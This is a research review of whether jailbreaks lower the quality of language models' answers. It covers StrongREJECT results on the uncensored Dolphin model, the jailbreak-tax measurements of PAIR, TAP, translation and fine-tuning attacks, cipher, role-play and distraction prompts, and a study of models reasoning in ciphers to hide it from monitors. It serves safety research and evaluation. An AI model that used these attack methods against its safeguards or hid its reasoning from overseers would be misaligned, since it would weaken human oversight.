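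The translation result is harder to interpret. Souly and colleagues used Google Translate when they reproduced the Scots Gaelic jailbreak on GPT-4. If they also used it for Dolphin's Zulu questions and answers, the software may have caused some of the garbling. The score would still reflect what a user of that jailbreak receives, but it would not measure Dolphin's ability alone.

For the readable formats, both the possible error and the effect are smaller. If the judge consistently scored encyclopedia articles 0.09 too low, that would account for the whole loss under that format. The human ratings are too sparse to rule this out. They covered 17 jailbreaks each on Dolphin and GPT-3.5 Turbo, nine on Llama 2 and four on GPT-4, with about 29 responses for each combination of model and jailbreak. That is enough to detect a large scoring error for a format, but not a small one. A much larger bias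 would be needed to explain the loss of 0.27 under the poem format.

Souly and colleagues found that the February judge scored poor answers accurately but scored good answers somewhat lower than the human raters did. More of Dolphin's good answers came from plain questions, so this error probably made the jailbroken answers look closer in quality to the plain ones than they were.

### What keyword matching does to the August graph

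The horizontal axis of the August graph has a more serious problem. The researchers measured the safety-trained models' willingness by keyword matching, which counts gibberish as willing.

A jailbreak might garble the request so badly that no model can follow it. GPT-4o would respond with muddled text that contains no refusal phrase, which would put the jailbreak on the right of the graph. Dolphin's response would also be muddled and score near zero, which would put it at the bottom. Enough points like this would produce a downward slope even if none of these jailbreaks had gotten a safety-trained model to help. Obfuscation is common enough for this to matter, since 15 of the 37 jailbreaks encode, translate or break up the text.

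The opposite corner of the graph, the top left, may have a similar problem. In the February experiment, the role-play jailbreak that shared the top score on Dolphin was also the only jailbreak to score above 0.5 on any safety-trained model (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Its score dropped to 0 on a later release of that model, and Souly and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained the model against it. A well-known jailbreak that newer models refuse but Dolphin answers well lands in the top left and also adds to the downward slope. Its position there reflects what developers had trained their models to refuse, not how jailbreaks affect ability.

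One can imitate the August graph with results from Nguyen and colleagues by using average keyword success on Llama 2 and Qwen3 as the measure of willingness, and comparing it with StrongREJECT-style success on Vicuna, which refused least. The correlation is −0.34 with all eight jailbreaks and −0.10 without the translation jailbreak, so most of the apparent trade-off in this small sample comes from the one jailbreak that disguises the request. Eight points are far too few to establish either correlation, and Vicuna is not an uncensored model.

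None of this affects the February comparison, which doesn't use the willingness of other models. But it weakens the August claim that jailbreaks reduce ability because, or to the extent that, they get past safety training. Part of the slope may arise because prompts that confuse one model also confuse another. The August paper's companion test, which added jailbreaks to harmless questions for GPT-4o, used the same horizontal axis and has the same weakness.

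The researchers could check this by having people label the explicit refusals and genuine attempts among the safety-trained models' responses. They could also redraw the graph without the obfuscation jailbreaks. If the slope remained, the case for a real trade-off would be much stronger.

### Cut-off answers and multiple attempts

The way the researchers ran the experiment can also lower a score, even if Dolphin's abilities haven't changed. In February, they limited the entire response to 1,000 tokens, including any extra material that the jailbreak requested. A model that writes poems before answering has fewer tokens left for the answer. The jailbreak with unrelated writing tasks also uses some of the tokens on other material, because it asks for an essay and a recipe as well as the answer.

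The limit is tighter for encoded text and rare languages, because models generally need more tokens to write the same content in them. The samples suggest that the limit had little effect on Dolphin's near-zero scores, since those responses were useless from the start. It could explain part of the loss for the poem and distraction jailbreaks. Repeating the test with a higher limit, or counting the answers that stopped mid-sentence, would show how large that part is.

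The August list also includes a jailbreak that can distort the comparison in the other direction. An attacking model keeps revising the request until it gets a useful response, so a gain from retrying could hide some damage from the rewriting.

### Easy questions

Souly and colleagues avoided questions "so complex that model capabilities greatly influence the answer". This kept the results from depending too much on which model was smartest, but it may also have hidden part of Dolphin's loss.

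The loss could grow with the number of steps in a task. In a hypothetical ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would complete the task about 82% of the time. If a jailbreak lowered its accuracy on each step to 95%, the completion rate would drop to about 60%. On a one-step question, the same jailbreak would lower accuracy by only three percentage points.

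The StrongREJECT questions therefore probably understate how much jailbreaks worsen Dolphin's performance on difficult tasks that it can usually manage. Jailbreaks cannot worsen its performance on tasks that are already beyond its ability.

### What one model can establish

The February result is enough to support the paper's original, modest claim that jailbreaks can make an uncensored model less useful to someone seeking harmful content, since one clear example proves that claim. Chance or a slightly biased judge can't explain losses this large, and they appeared with some prompts that Dolphin could read.

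Results from one model cannot show how common or how large the effect is in others. Dolphin 2.6 came out in 2023, and Cognitive Computations fine-tuned it for three days on data that included a lot of programming code. Its trouble with poems or ciphers may come from Mixtral, from this fine-tuning, or from the jailbreaks being hard for any model of its ability. To separate these causes, researchers could give both Dolphin and the official Mixtral chat model harmless questions with the same jailbreaks added.

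Other ways of removing refusals may also leave a model with different weaknesses. For example, erasing the direction in a model's internal activity that governs refusal changes the model differently than fine-tuning it on filtered conversations does. Dolphin's scores of zero on encoded text are the result least likely to carry over to newer models, since even the original GPT-4 could read Base64.

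No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on another publicly available uncensored model. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss more directly, using questions with known answers, but it tested models trained to refuse harmless topics rather than uncensored ones.

The closest later test is in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), by Murphy, Bowen and colleagues. Bowen was also a lead researcher on StrongREJECT. The team fine-tuned commercial and open models on harmful examples, then scored their answers to 60 StrongREJECT prompts with and without jailbreaks. However, not all of the fine-tuned models were as willing as Dolphin. GPT-4o scored only about 0.35 on plain questions after this training, probably because it still refused many of them. A jailbreak had much more room to improve that score than a starting score of 0.78.

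Even so, one of their results resembles Dolphin's. Prompts that used ciphers or rare languages scored far lower than refusals alone would explain, so the models often tried to answer but did so poorly.

Murphy and colleagues also trained models on harmful examples that already contained a jailbreak, then used the same jailbreak when testing them. With jailbreaks that set a model's helpfulness against its safety training, the scores came close to the maximum. A model can therefore give very good answers to a prompt containing a jailbreak, at least when it has been trained on that jailbreak. Dolphin's model card mentions no such training, and some of Dolphin's losses may reflect how unfamiliar the prompts were.

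## Why a jailbreak prompt can make answers worse

A jailbreak can make an answer worse in at least four ways. It may disguise the request so heavily that the model can't read it, or can't reason in the disguised form. It may give the model other work to do alongside the answer. It may change the question, so that the model answers something the user didn't ask. Or it may resemble prompts the model has learned to refuse, which can bring back refusals and make the model less willing to answer. The first three can lower the quality of answers even from an uncensored model that never refuses.

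### Disguising the request

To answer an encoded question, a model must recover the original text, work out an answer and, under some jailbreaks, write that answer in the same code. It can fail at any of these steps even if it could answer the same question correctly in plain text.

Souly and colleagues give two examples in which an encoding caused GPT-4 to get a harmless physics question wrong, though it apparently knew the physics. The question asked what a step-up transformer increases, and the correct option was A, voltage. When they encoded the question in ROT13, GPT-4 misread the list of options, restated voltage as option B, and answered B. Under a jailbreak that used Base64, GPT-4 decoded the question and stated the right answer, then made a mistake when encoding its final choice.

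Many models read ciphers badly. *CipherBank*, a test of 2,358 decryption problems, exposed large gaps in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and also in the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their working before they answer. These models are all more than a year old now. A model can also read a cipher partially. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) compared reversible substitution ciphers with text scrambled so that it couldn't be decoded. Six models did slightly but consistently better on the reversible ciphers, which suggests that they were decoding some of the text internally. Dolphin's garbled response to ROT13 fits this pattern.

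In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) studied whether a model could hide its reasoning from someone monitoring it. They prompted or fine-tuned up to ten models to reason in each of 28 ciphers, including translated and compressed text, and measured their accuracy on maths problems. Accuracy could drop sharply even when a model could translate the cipher accurately into English. The strongest models reasoned well in familiar ciphers such as ROT13 but struggled with obscure ones, and models tended to reason better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data. Further fine-tuning improved accuracy only slowly.

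With rare languages, models seem to struggle mainly with reading the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) traces most of the loss in performance to models failing to translate the question into the language they reason in, usually English. The researchers built a detector for these failures and supplied an English translation only when it flagged one. With translations for about 20% of the questions, the small model Qwen3-4B did nearly as well as with translations for all of them.

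These findings are compatible because the multilingual models could reason in English once they had understood the question, whereas Guo and colleagues made models reason in the cipher. A jailbreak that disguises only the question should therefore worsen answers less if the model can decode it and then reason in plain English. If the jailbreak also requires an encoded answer, a model that doesn't write out its reasoning first has to reason in the code.

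If an uncensored model would have answered the readable question, a disguise can only cost it accuracy.

### Giving the model other work

Many jailbreaks leave the request readable but surround it with other material. Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that irrelevant text lowers accuracy. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes an experiment that added between one and 15 irrelevant statements to maths word problems. All six models got worse as the number rose. At one level of difficulty, Grok-3-Beta got 43% of the reasoning steps right with one irrelevant statement and 19% with 15. Performance fell more steeply on problems that needed more steps, which is another reason to think that StrongREJECT's fairly easy questions understate the damage.

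Training can reduce this weakness. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on the language model of that name, reports that irrelevant documents cut the model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%. Training it on questions accompanied by irrelevant material reduced the drop to 10%.

Some recent models lose little accuracy on average when a prompt contains irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. The average accuracy of GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of them. But accuracy on some individual questions rose or fell sharply. On a test of graduate-level science, Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points overall and 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The affected questions differed between models, so a few striking examples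 of a jailbreak improving or ruining an answer are poor evidence of its usual effect.

Models can also ignore made-up words more easily than instructions. A distraction jailbreak may ask for an essay and a recipe, and the model has to write both to follow the prompt. These extra tasks don't always ruin the answer. In one of Souly and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 wrote an essay on flowers that turned into an accounting problem, solved the problem correctly, and finished with a cookie recipe. But Dolphin's score fell sharply under the same type of jailbreak.

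Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced the interference inside five open base models. In one example, a short remark about computers before the words "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin". The models' information about the subject of the question was still intact. The problem came partly from a small group of attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the remark and contributed less to the correct answer. When the researchers blocked attention from about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, to the irrelevant text, the models recovered on average 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

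These were base models, so the interference doesn't seem to depend on refusal training, and removing a model's refusals gives no reason to expect it to go away.

#### Formats

An early paper by Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a structured format. Kurt's critique, described in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), attributed this to how the researchers wrote their prompts and extracted the answers. Later work supports a real effect that varies between models. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports losses in reasoning and writing in every open model tested, while recent closed models were mostly unaffected. The instruction to use a format caused most of the loss, and software that forced the output to fit the format added little.

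*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) proposes that following a format competes with reasoning for the same limited capacity, so performance drops when a task is already near the model's limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% whatever the format, while the smaller Claude Haiku lost 36 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, still dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The effect therefore depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the strength of the model.

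*The Format Tax* also reports that models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and reformatted afterwards. The format apparently interferes with working out the answer without removing the underlying ability. This is a plausible explanation for why Dolphin did worse when it had to write poems or an encyclopedia article, although nobody has tested it on Dolphin.

#### Characters

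Research on personas is more divided. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) covers 12 personas and six models. Every expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the shortest version did the least harm. But *Principled Personas* (2025) concludes that expert personas usually help or make no difference. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, caused the clearest losses in that paper, often even in the largest models.

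Relevance also mattered in *Who's Asking?* (2025), which gave the persona to the user instead of the model. Personas related to the question sometimes raised accuracy, but unrelated ones typically lowered it, by as much as 55% of its normal level on a set of biomedical questions.

Role-play jailbreaks generally use characters who ignore rules, and few of the character's details relate to the question. The jailbreak is therefore likely to make answers somewhat worse, but the effect can be small. In the February experiment, the role-play jailbreak did not measurably worsen Dolphin's answers.

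In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used more elaborate prompts that combined a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. With the scenario and instructions from one of these prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave useful help on only 14.3% of 258 harmless requests, and 57.4% of its responses were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. There are no matching figures for the plain requests, so these results don't show how much the added text reduced answer quality. The 256-token limit on each response probably also made the results worse. Still, a prompt that produces so few useful answers to harmless requests is unlikely to improve answers in general.

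### Changing the question

A model that rewrites a request may drop a detail, make the aim vaguer or substitute a milder task. The target model can then answer the rewritten request well but still give a poor answer to the original. An automated attack may make this drift more likely if it stops as soon as the target answers the latest version. A judge can detect the drift only by comparing the response with the original request, as the StrongREJECT judge does.

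Translation can have the same effect. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-4 an accounting question about a labour rate variance, which is the cost of paying workers a different hourly wage than planned. GPT-4 answered the plain version correctly. When the question was translated into Zulu, the response contained a calculation of the "labor cost variable" and the wrong choice of option. The example doesn't show whether GPT-4 or the translation caused the error.

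Sometimes the model only repeats the question. GPT-4 did this when a jailbreak presented the accounting problem as a compressed request. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found the same behavior with a jailbreak that splits a request into pieces. Automatic judges had given it a success rate of 85% on Qwen1.5 14B. When the researchers read the responses, they found the model had often just restated the harmful question, and they dropped the jailbreak from their main analysis of that model.

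A scenario can also change what a request means. In Chowdhury and colleagues' test of harmless requests, the judge found harmful help in 31.4% of Llama's responses, even though none of the requests had asked for it. The scenario was a security exercise in which the model simulated an adversary, so a harmful answer fitted the scenario better than it did the request. The researchers wrote the harmless requests themselves, and nobody checked them independently. Removing two pairs with known defects barely changed the result.

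Distraction alone seems to cause fewer mistakes of this kind. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the errors that GPT-5.4 made when irrelevant text came before the question but not when the text was absent. On one difficult multiple-choice test, 61.6% of these were calculation errors, and in 6.3% GPT-5.4 had solved the wrong problem.

Rewriting a question doesn't always change it much, as the two successful families of rewriting attacks in the August StrongREJECT experiments suggest, but Nikolić and colleagues found that some rewriting attacks made models much less accurate. When rewriting makes a question milder, that may be why the attack works on a safety-trained model, but it doesn't help with an uncensored model that would have answered the original.

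### Bringing back a refusal

Developers can collect known jailbreaks and train their next model to refuse them. The model may then refuse a prompt because it contains a jailbreak's wording. Souly and colleagues suspected this was why one role-play jailbreak's score on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 0 between the June and November 2023 versions.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions and a score of 0 can mean a useless answer as well as a refusal. A better test would put harmless questions inside the same jailbreak. If the November version refused those and the June version didn't, the jailbreak's wording would be the likely cause of the refusals.

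This explanation is only a hypothesis for uncensored models, because no study appears to have counted the questions that such a model answers when asked plainly but refuses inside a jailbreak. It is most plausible for a model that someone altered after its developer had trained it against known jailbreaks, since some of that training might survive. Dolphin was probably built from a base model, so it would have had to learn to associate jailbreaks with refusal from its pretraining text or from refusals left in its fine-tuning data.

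Chowdhury and colleagues' results do not support the hypothesis, although they tested only safety-trained models. Their role-play prompts sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Gemma 2 also refused fewer harmless requests. It refused 18.1% of those based on AdvBench when asked plainly, but at most 0.8% inside any of the four role-play prompts. However, the researchers had written these prompts themselves, so no developer could have trained a model on their exact wording, and a famous jailbreak might have a different effect.

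If a jailbreak does bring refusals back, willingness falls while the remaining answers may be as good as before.

### What happens inside the model

Ball and colleagues looked for an internal signal of harmfulness in four chat models, using the average difference between each model's activity on harmful requests and on harmless rewrites. Effective jailbreaks weakened this signal in most of the models, but by very different amounts, and those that weakened it more did not clearly succeed more often. Jailbreaks that asked for poems or unrelated writing tended to weaken the signal most, yet the poem jailbreak succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. One role-play jailbreak weakened the signal much less in Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded on 97% of requests.

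Poems and unrelated writing tasks also made Dolphin's answers much worse. Other material in the prompt may draw the model's processing away from the request, which could both weaken its detection of harm and lower the quality of its answers. This is a guess based on two types of jailbreak and different models, but researchers could test it by measuring both effects in one uncensored model.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured a similar signal at two points, using requests for which the role-play had overcome the model's refusal. In three models, the difference in this signal between harmful and harmless AdvBench requests was about 75–80% of its usual strength while the model processed the request, but only 9–14% just before the answer began. The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had faded by the point where it could prevent an answer.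 Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the end of the prompt, so part of what they called perceived harmfulness may have been the model's tendency to refuse.

The faded signal was also at least a partial cause of the lost refusals. When Chowdhury and colleagues restored it, some models went back to refusing every request in the group. In an uncensored model, this signal no longer reliably leads to a refusal, so a jailbreak that weakens it prevents few additional refusals.

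To separate the effects of the persona, the scenario and the answer instructions, researchers in the same study tested every combination on 457 harmful requests. A language model then sorted the responses. "Other" covers safe discussion, irrelevant text and answers with too little detail to help. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Parts of the role-play prompt | Refusal | Harmful help | Other | Harmful help among non-refusals |
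|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% | 63% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% | 54% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% | 66% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% | 86% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% | 84% |

The figures are averages over three safety-trained models and four role-play prompts. A drop in refusals need not bring an equal rise in harmful help. Adding only the scenario cut refusals by 14 points but raised harmful help by just 5.4, with most of the difference going into "other". Refusals were almost the same whether the scenario was combined with a persona or with instructions, but harmful help was 15 points more common with instructions.

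These labels are rough. The judge marked about 16% of its verdicts as uncertain in a larger set that included a fourth model, and partial help counted the same as a thorough answer. The models may also have attempted different requests under different prompts, which would affect the last column.

An uncensored model rarely refuses, so a role-play prompt can mainly shift its responses between harmful help and "other". A persona and a scenario might shift some responses towards "other". Clear instructions might shift some towards harmful help, but they are a normal part of prompting and aren't specific to getting around refusals.

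Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated refusal from the production of harmful answers more directly in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers in three safety-trained models, then set the most important ones to zero, except those that ordinary tasks relied on. This removed only 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. StrongREJECT scores under strong jailbreaks fell sharply, while most other abilities survived, with instruction-following declining the most.

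The altered models could still refuse harmful requests and explain why the requests were dangerous. When the researchers instead removed parameters that supported refusal, the models could still produce harmful answers. Models that had lost both abilities often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

How well a model can answer is therefore separate from whether it refuses, and a prompt designed to get around refusals has no obvious way to improve the answer. Orgad and colleagues changed the models, not the wording of requests, so their experiment can't show whether jailbreak prompts disturb the parameters behind harmful answers.

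Some uncensored models may not have this separation. It was weaker in base models than in their safety-trained versions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model without explicit safety training, it disappeared after the researchers removed refusal. Dolphin is based on another Mistral model and probably lacks such training too, so it may well use largely the same parameters for harmful and harmless answers. If so, a jailbreak that makes Dolphin worse at ordinary questions should also make it worse at forbidden ones.

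## Measuring the loss with questions that have known answers

Harmful answers are hard to assess because few people have the expertise to judge instructions for a dangerous task, and nobody can responsibly try them out. Researchers have therefore applied jailbreaks to harmless questions with known answers. They assume that a prompt that makes a model worse at school maths or general knowledge will also make it worse at answering forbidden prompts. Checking responses against an answer key exposes confident mistakes that might convince a judge.

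### GPT-4 on general knowledge questions

Souly and colleagues tried this in the February 2024 version of their paper. They drew three questions at random from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and gave them to GPT-4, both without a jailbreak and under ten jailbreaks. They dropped three questions because of errors while running the jailbreaks, which left 168.

Researchers often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as its next word. This doesn't work when a jailbreak dictates how the answer begins or asks for an encoded reply. Souly and colleagues instead let GPT-4 write up to 1,000 tokens and used the system prompt to ask for a clearly marked final letter. They decoded replies in Base64 or ROT13 so that answers weren't marked wrong just because they were encoded.

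GPT-4 got 78% of the plain questions right. Its accuracy fell to 35% under ROT13 and below 50% when the questions were in Hmong or Zulu. Most of the ten jailbreaks lowered accuracy. With 168 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about six to eight points, so chance could explain small drops but not the largest ones.

The ROT13 result is even worse than it looks, because random guessing among four options gets 25% right. GPT-4 scored 53 points above guessing on the plain questions but only 10 points above it under ROT13, so it lost about four-fifths of its advantage.

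These percentages leave out responses with no valid answer. Such responses made up less than 10% for every jailbreak except one that splits sensitive words into pieces. When the researchers ran the test without the special system prompt, more than 60% of the responses under one combined jailbreak had no valid answer. Accuracy among valid answers therefore understates the damage, because a response with no valid answer is no more useful than a wrong one.

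ROT13, Hmong and Zulu were also among the least effective jailbreaks on the forbidden prompts. This is some evidence that a jailbreak which makes harmless answers worse also makes harmful ones worse, which the method depends on. But all three disguise the request, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks that use role-play or unusual formats.

For the August version, Souly and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o with 171 MMLU questions. The jailbreaks that best avoided refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy. Like the Dolphin graph, this test relied on keyword matching, but its accuracy scores came from an answer key, so a biased judge cannot explain the drop.

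GPT-4o may also have refused some harmless questions because they appeared inside well-known jailbreaks. If those refusals were counted as wrong answers, they would look like a loss of ability.

### Making a model refuse maths

In the MMLU tests, the jailbreaks had no refusal to overcome. Nikolić and colleagues wanted to test jailbreaks that get past a refusal while still using questions with known answers, so they made models refuse questions on harmless subjects.

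The experiments used 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, and 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. They also used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

The simplest way to make a model refuse was to add an instruction to the system prompt, such as not to answer questions about biology. The jailbreaks could not remove this instruction. With a similar instruction about maths, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems. The researchers also fine-tuned models on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 questions paired with refusals, after which the 70B model refused 95.5% of the maths problems.

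Both methods create artificial refusals, which may be easier or harder to overcome than those a developer trains into a model. The researchers therefore built a third test, EvilMath, that relied on a model's existing safety training. GPT-4o reworded GSM8K problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, but kept the numbers and logic the same. If the target model still answered a problem, GPT-4o tried again with another subject, up to five times. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused 92.8% of the resulting problems.

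Rewording a problem can make it harder or unsolvable, so the researchers needed a control. They had each EvilMath problem reworded again around harmless but unusual things, such as unicorns and magic potions, and called this set UnicornMath. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model had solved its UnicornMath counterpart.

The control was important because Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath problems. If the researchers had compared jailbroken answers on EvilMath with plain answers on GSM8K, they would have blamed the jailbreaks for a drop in accuracy caused by the rewording. The filter may still have introduced a smaller bias, because a model gets some problems right by luck and would probably do slightly worse on the selected problems if it tried them again, even without a jailbreak.

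### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy on the plain questions before the researchers made it refuse. JailUtil is the refusing model's accuracy under a jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. A tax of 0 means the jailbroken answers are as accurate as the unaltered model's, and a tax of 1, or 100%, means they are all wrong.

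Llama 3.1 70B, for example, normally solves 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets the refusing version to answer 600 of 1,000 problems, and 420 of those answers are correct. JailUtil is 420/600, or 70%, and the tax is (93.9 − 70)/93.9, or about 25%. The tax excludes the 400 unanswered problems, and when they are included, the user gets correct answers to only 42% of the problems.

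The share of questions answered measures willingness to answer, and JailUtil measures the quality of the answers. An uncensored model is already willing to answer, so the tax measures most of what a jailbreak could change.

The paper defines an answered maths question inconsistently. One passage defines a jailbreak as successful only when the answer is numerically correct, which would make JailUtil 100% by definition. The formula makes sense only if success means giving any answer in the required format. Under that definition, the calculation excludes garbled responses with no recognizable answer, as it did in the MMLU test, so the tax again understates the damage.

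The formula also compares accuracy on different sets of questions. BaseUtil covers every question, while JailUtil covers only those the jailbroken model answered. If a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions, its tax will look too low.

### Which jailbreaks cost the most

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks. Two were baselines meant to reverse the artificial refusals directly, one by adding a system-prompt instruction to answer and the other by fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions and answers. Many-shot prompting filled the prompt with 50, 100 or 200 examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions. Two other attacks searched automatically for wording that would make the model comply, and another translated the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili.

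The remaining two, PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. PAIR revises one version at a time, while TAP explores several branches. PAIR had the largest tax, at about 91% on GSM8K (the abstract gives a maximum of 92%). For Llama 3.1 70B, a 91% tax means that accuracy fell from 93.9% to about 8.5%.

Other attacks did little damage to accuracy. The added system-prompt instruction had no measurable effect on it in maths or biology, and fine-tuning and many-shot prompting preserved most of it. These results are strong evidence that the refusals had not made the model less able. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B on subjects it had not been told to refuse. The version fine-tuned to refuse maths scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% for the unaltered model.

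The low tax for many-shot prompting is less certain in biology, where the method got past fewer than 20% of the refusals. The tax there was measured on fewer than 200 of the 1,000 questions, and those may have been unusually easy.

Fine-tuning is the most relevant attack for this subject because it changes the model instead of the prompt, as hobbyists do when they make a safety-trained model uncensored. It made a model that refused maths questions answer them with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that removing refusals need not make a model much less accurate. However, training on correct answers in the same subject may have helped the model recover its accuracy, and people who make uncensored models don't always use such data.

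An attack's success at overcoming refusals was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning and PAIR overcame similar shares of refusals in biology but had very different effects on accuracy. The same was true of TAP and one of the automated searches in maths. The relationship was also weak in the models the researchers had fine-tuned to refuse. These results count against the August StrongREJECT paper's broad claim that jailbreaks that are better at overcoming refusals tend to reduce ability more. The way a jailbreak changes the prompt seems to matter more.

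Claude 3.5 Haiku lost less accuracy on EvilMath. The largest loss under any attack was 26%, and PAIR and TAP each got the model to answer more than 99% of the problems. The jailbreak tax is therefore not just a product of artificial refusals, although this test used a different model and baseline from the Llama experiments.

#### Harder problems

If mistakes add up over many steps, jailbreaks should reduce accuracy more on harder problems. Nikolić and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on three levels of MATH. On the hardest level, PAIR removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy, while TAP and translation each removed more than 40%. But the loss did not rise consistently with difficulty, and for both PAIR and TAP it was largest on GSM8K.

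The type of question may explain this better than its difficulty. A school word problem spreads numbers and their relationships through a short story, and an attacking model can easily lose one when it rewrites the story. A competition problem is often a compact formula, which is easier to copy intact. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They told the attacking model in TAP to keep the question's core information and tried a version of PAIR with a similar instruction, but a model may not follow such an instruction perfectly.

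Multiple-choice questions also limit how high the tax can go. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 79.2% of the WMDP questions right, and guessing would give about 25%. A jailbreak that reduced the model to guessing would have a tax of about 68%. On GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, guesses would rarely be right, so the tax would be close to 100%. This difference in format may explain part of the gap between the subjects.

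### The unaltered model as a stand-in for an uncensored one

The refusing model would be a poor baseline because it answers so few plain questions. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.4% of the maths problems with a system prompt instructing it to refuse, and we could learn almost nothing about its ability from its accuracy on those few. The unaltered model has the same knowledge and answers all the questions, so its accuracy shows what a user could get if the model didn't refuse.

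An uncensored model is similar because it also answers plainly worded questions. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B can therefore provide an estimate of how differently one jailbreak would affect the two kinds of model. The table assumes that a jailbreak with a 91% tax gets an answer to every question and would have the same tax on the unaltered model.

| Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K | Correct answers, plain question | Correct answers, with the jailbreak |
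|---|---|---|
| Told to refuse maths | At most 0.4% | About 8.5% |
| Unaltered | 93.9% | About 8.5% |

The jailbreak would make the refusing model at least twenty times as useful and destroy most of the unaltered model's usefulness.

The assumption of equal damage is the weakest part of this comparison, because Nikolić and colleagues did not apply the jailbreaks to the unaltered model. Translation and many-shot prompting use the same text whether or not the model would refuse, so the damage should be fairly similar in both cases. PAIR keeps rewriting the question until it classifies the model's response as compliant. An uncensored model would probably comply with an early version, before the question had changed much, so the loss could be far smaller than 91%.

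The MMLU tests were closer to the case of an uncensored model because GPT-4 was already willing to answer the questions. However, GPT-4 still had its safety training, which could have affected how it responded to a suspicious prompt. Neither method accounts for damage that uncensoring may do to a model.

There is also some evidence that the loss is smaller on tasks closer to real misuse. Nikolić and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a 2024 test in which models use software tools to carry out harmful tasks, which found that jailbreaking did little damage to ability. That result came from only one jailbreak, and a language model did part of the scoring. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without refusal training, so that researchers can measure the loss on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity.

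### Why PAIR looks effective in one study and costly in another

PAIR caused the largest loss in accuracy in these experiments, but in August 2024 Souly and colleagues named it one of the most effective jailbreaks. The single jailbreak that scored highest in their test, like PAIR, used one model to persuade or manipulate another. It averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 on each of the three safety-trained models.

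The two findings rest on partly different comparisons. The StrongREJECT ranking compares jailbreaks with each other on models that would otherwise refuse, so an attack can rank highly because most of the others fail. The jailbreak tax compares the answers an attack produces with those of a model that doesn't refuse. PAIR could be the best way to get an answer from GPT-4o and still produce worse answers than a plain question to an equally capable uncensored model.

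That can't explain the whole gap. If PAIR had reduced the value of answers to StrongREJECT's forbidden prompts by 91%, an accurate judge would have given it an average of at most 0.09. Either the judge missed many bad answers or PAIR did much less damage on those prompts.

#### Did the judge miss wrong answers?

The StrongREJECT judge does not score accuracy, so it may have given high scores to detailed but wrong answers. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a jailbroken model worked through a problem about two workers' pay and explained each step, but it applied some of the pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. Someone who didn't check the arithmetic might find the answer convincing.

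In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a judge from another benchmark gave an average score of 0.961 out of 1 even to replies that agreed to help but contained nothing useful. StrongREJECT counts such replies as refusals, so it should avoid this particular error.

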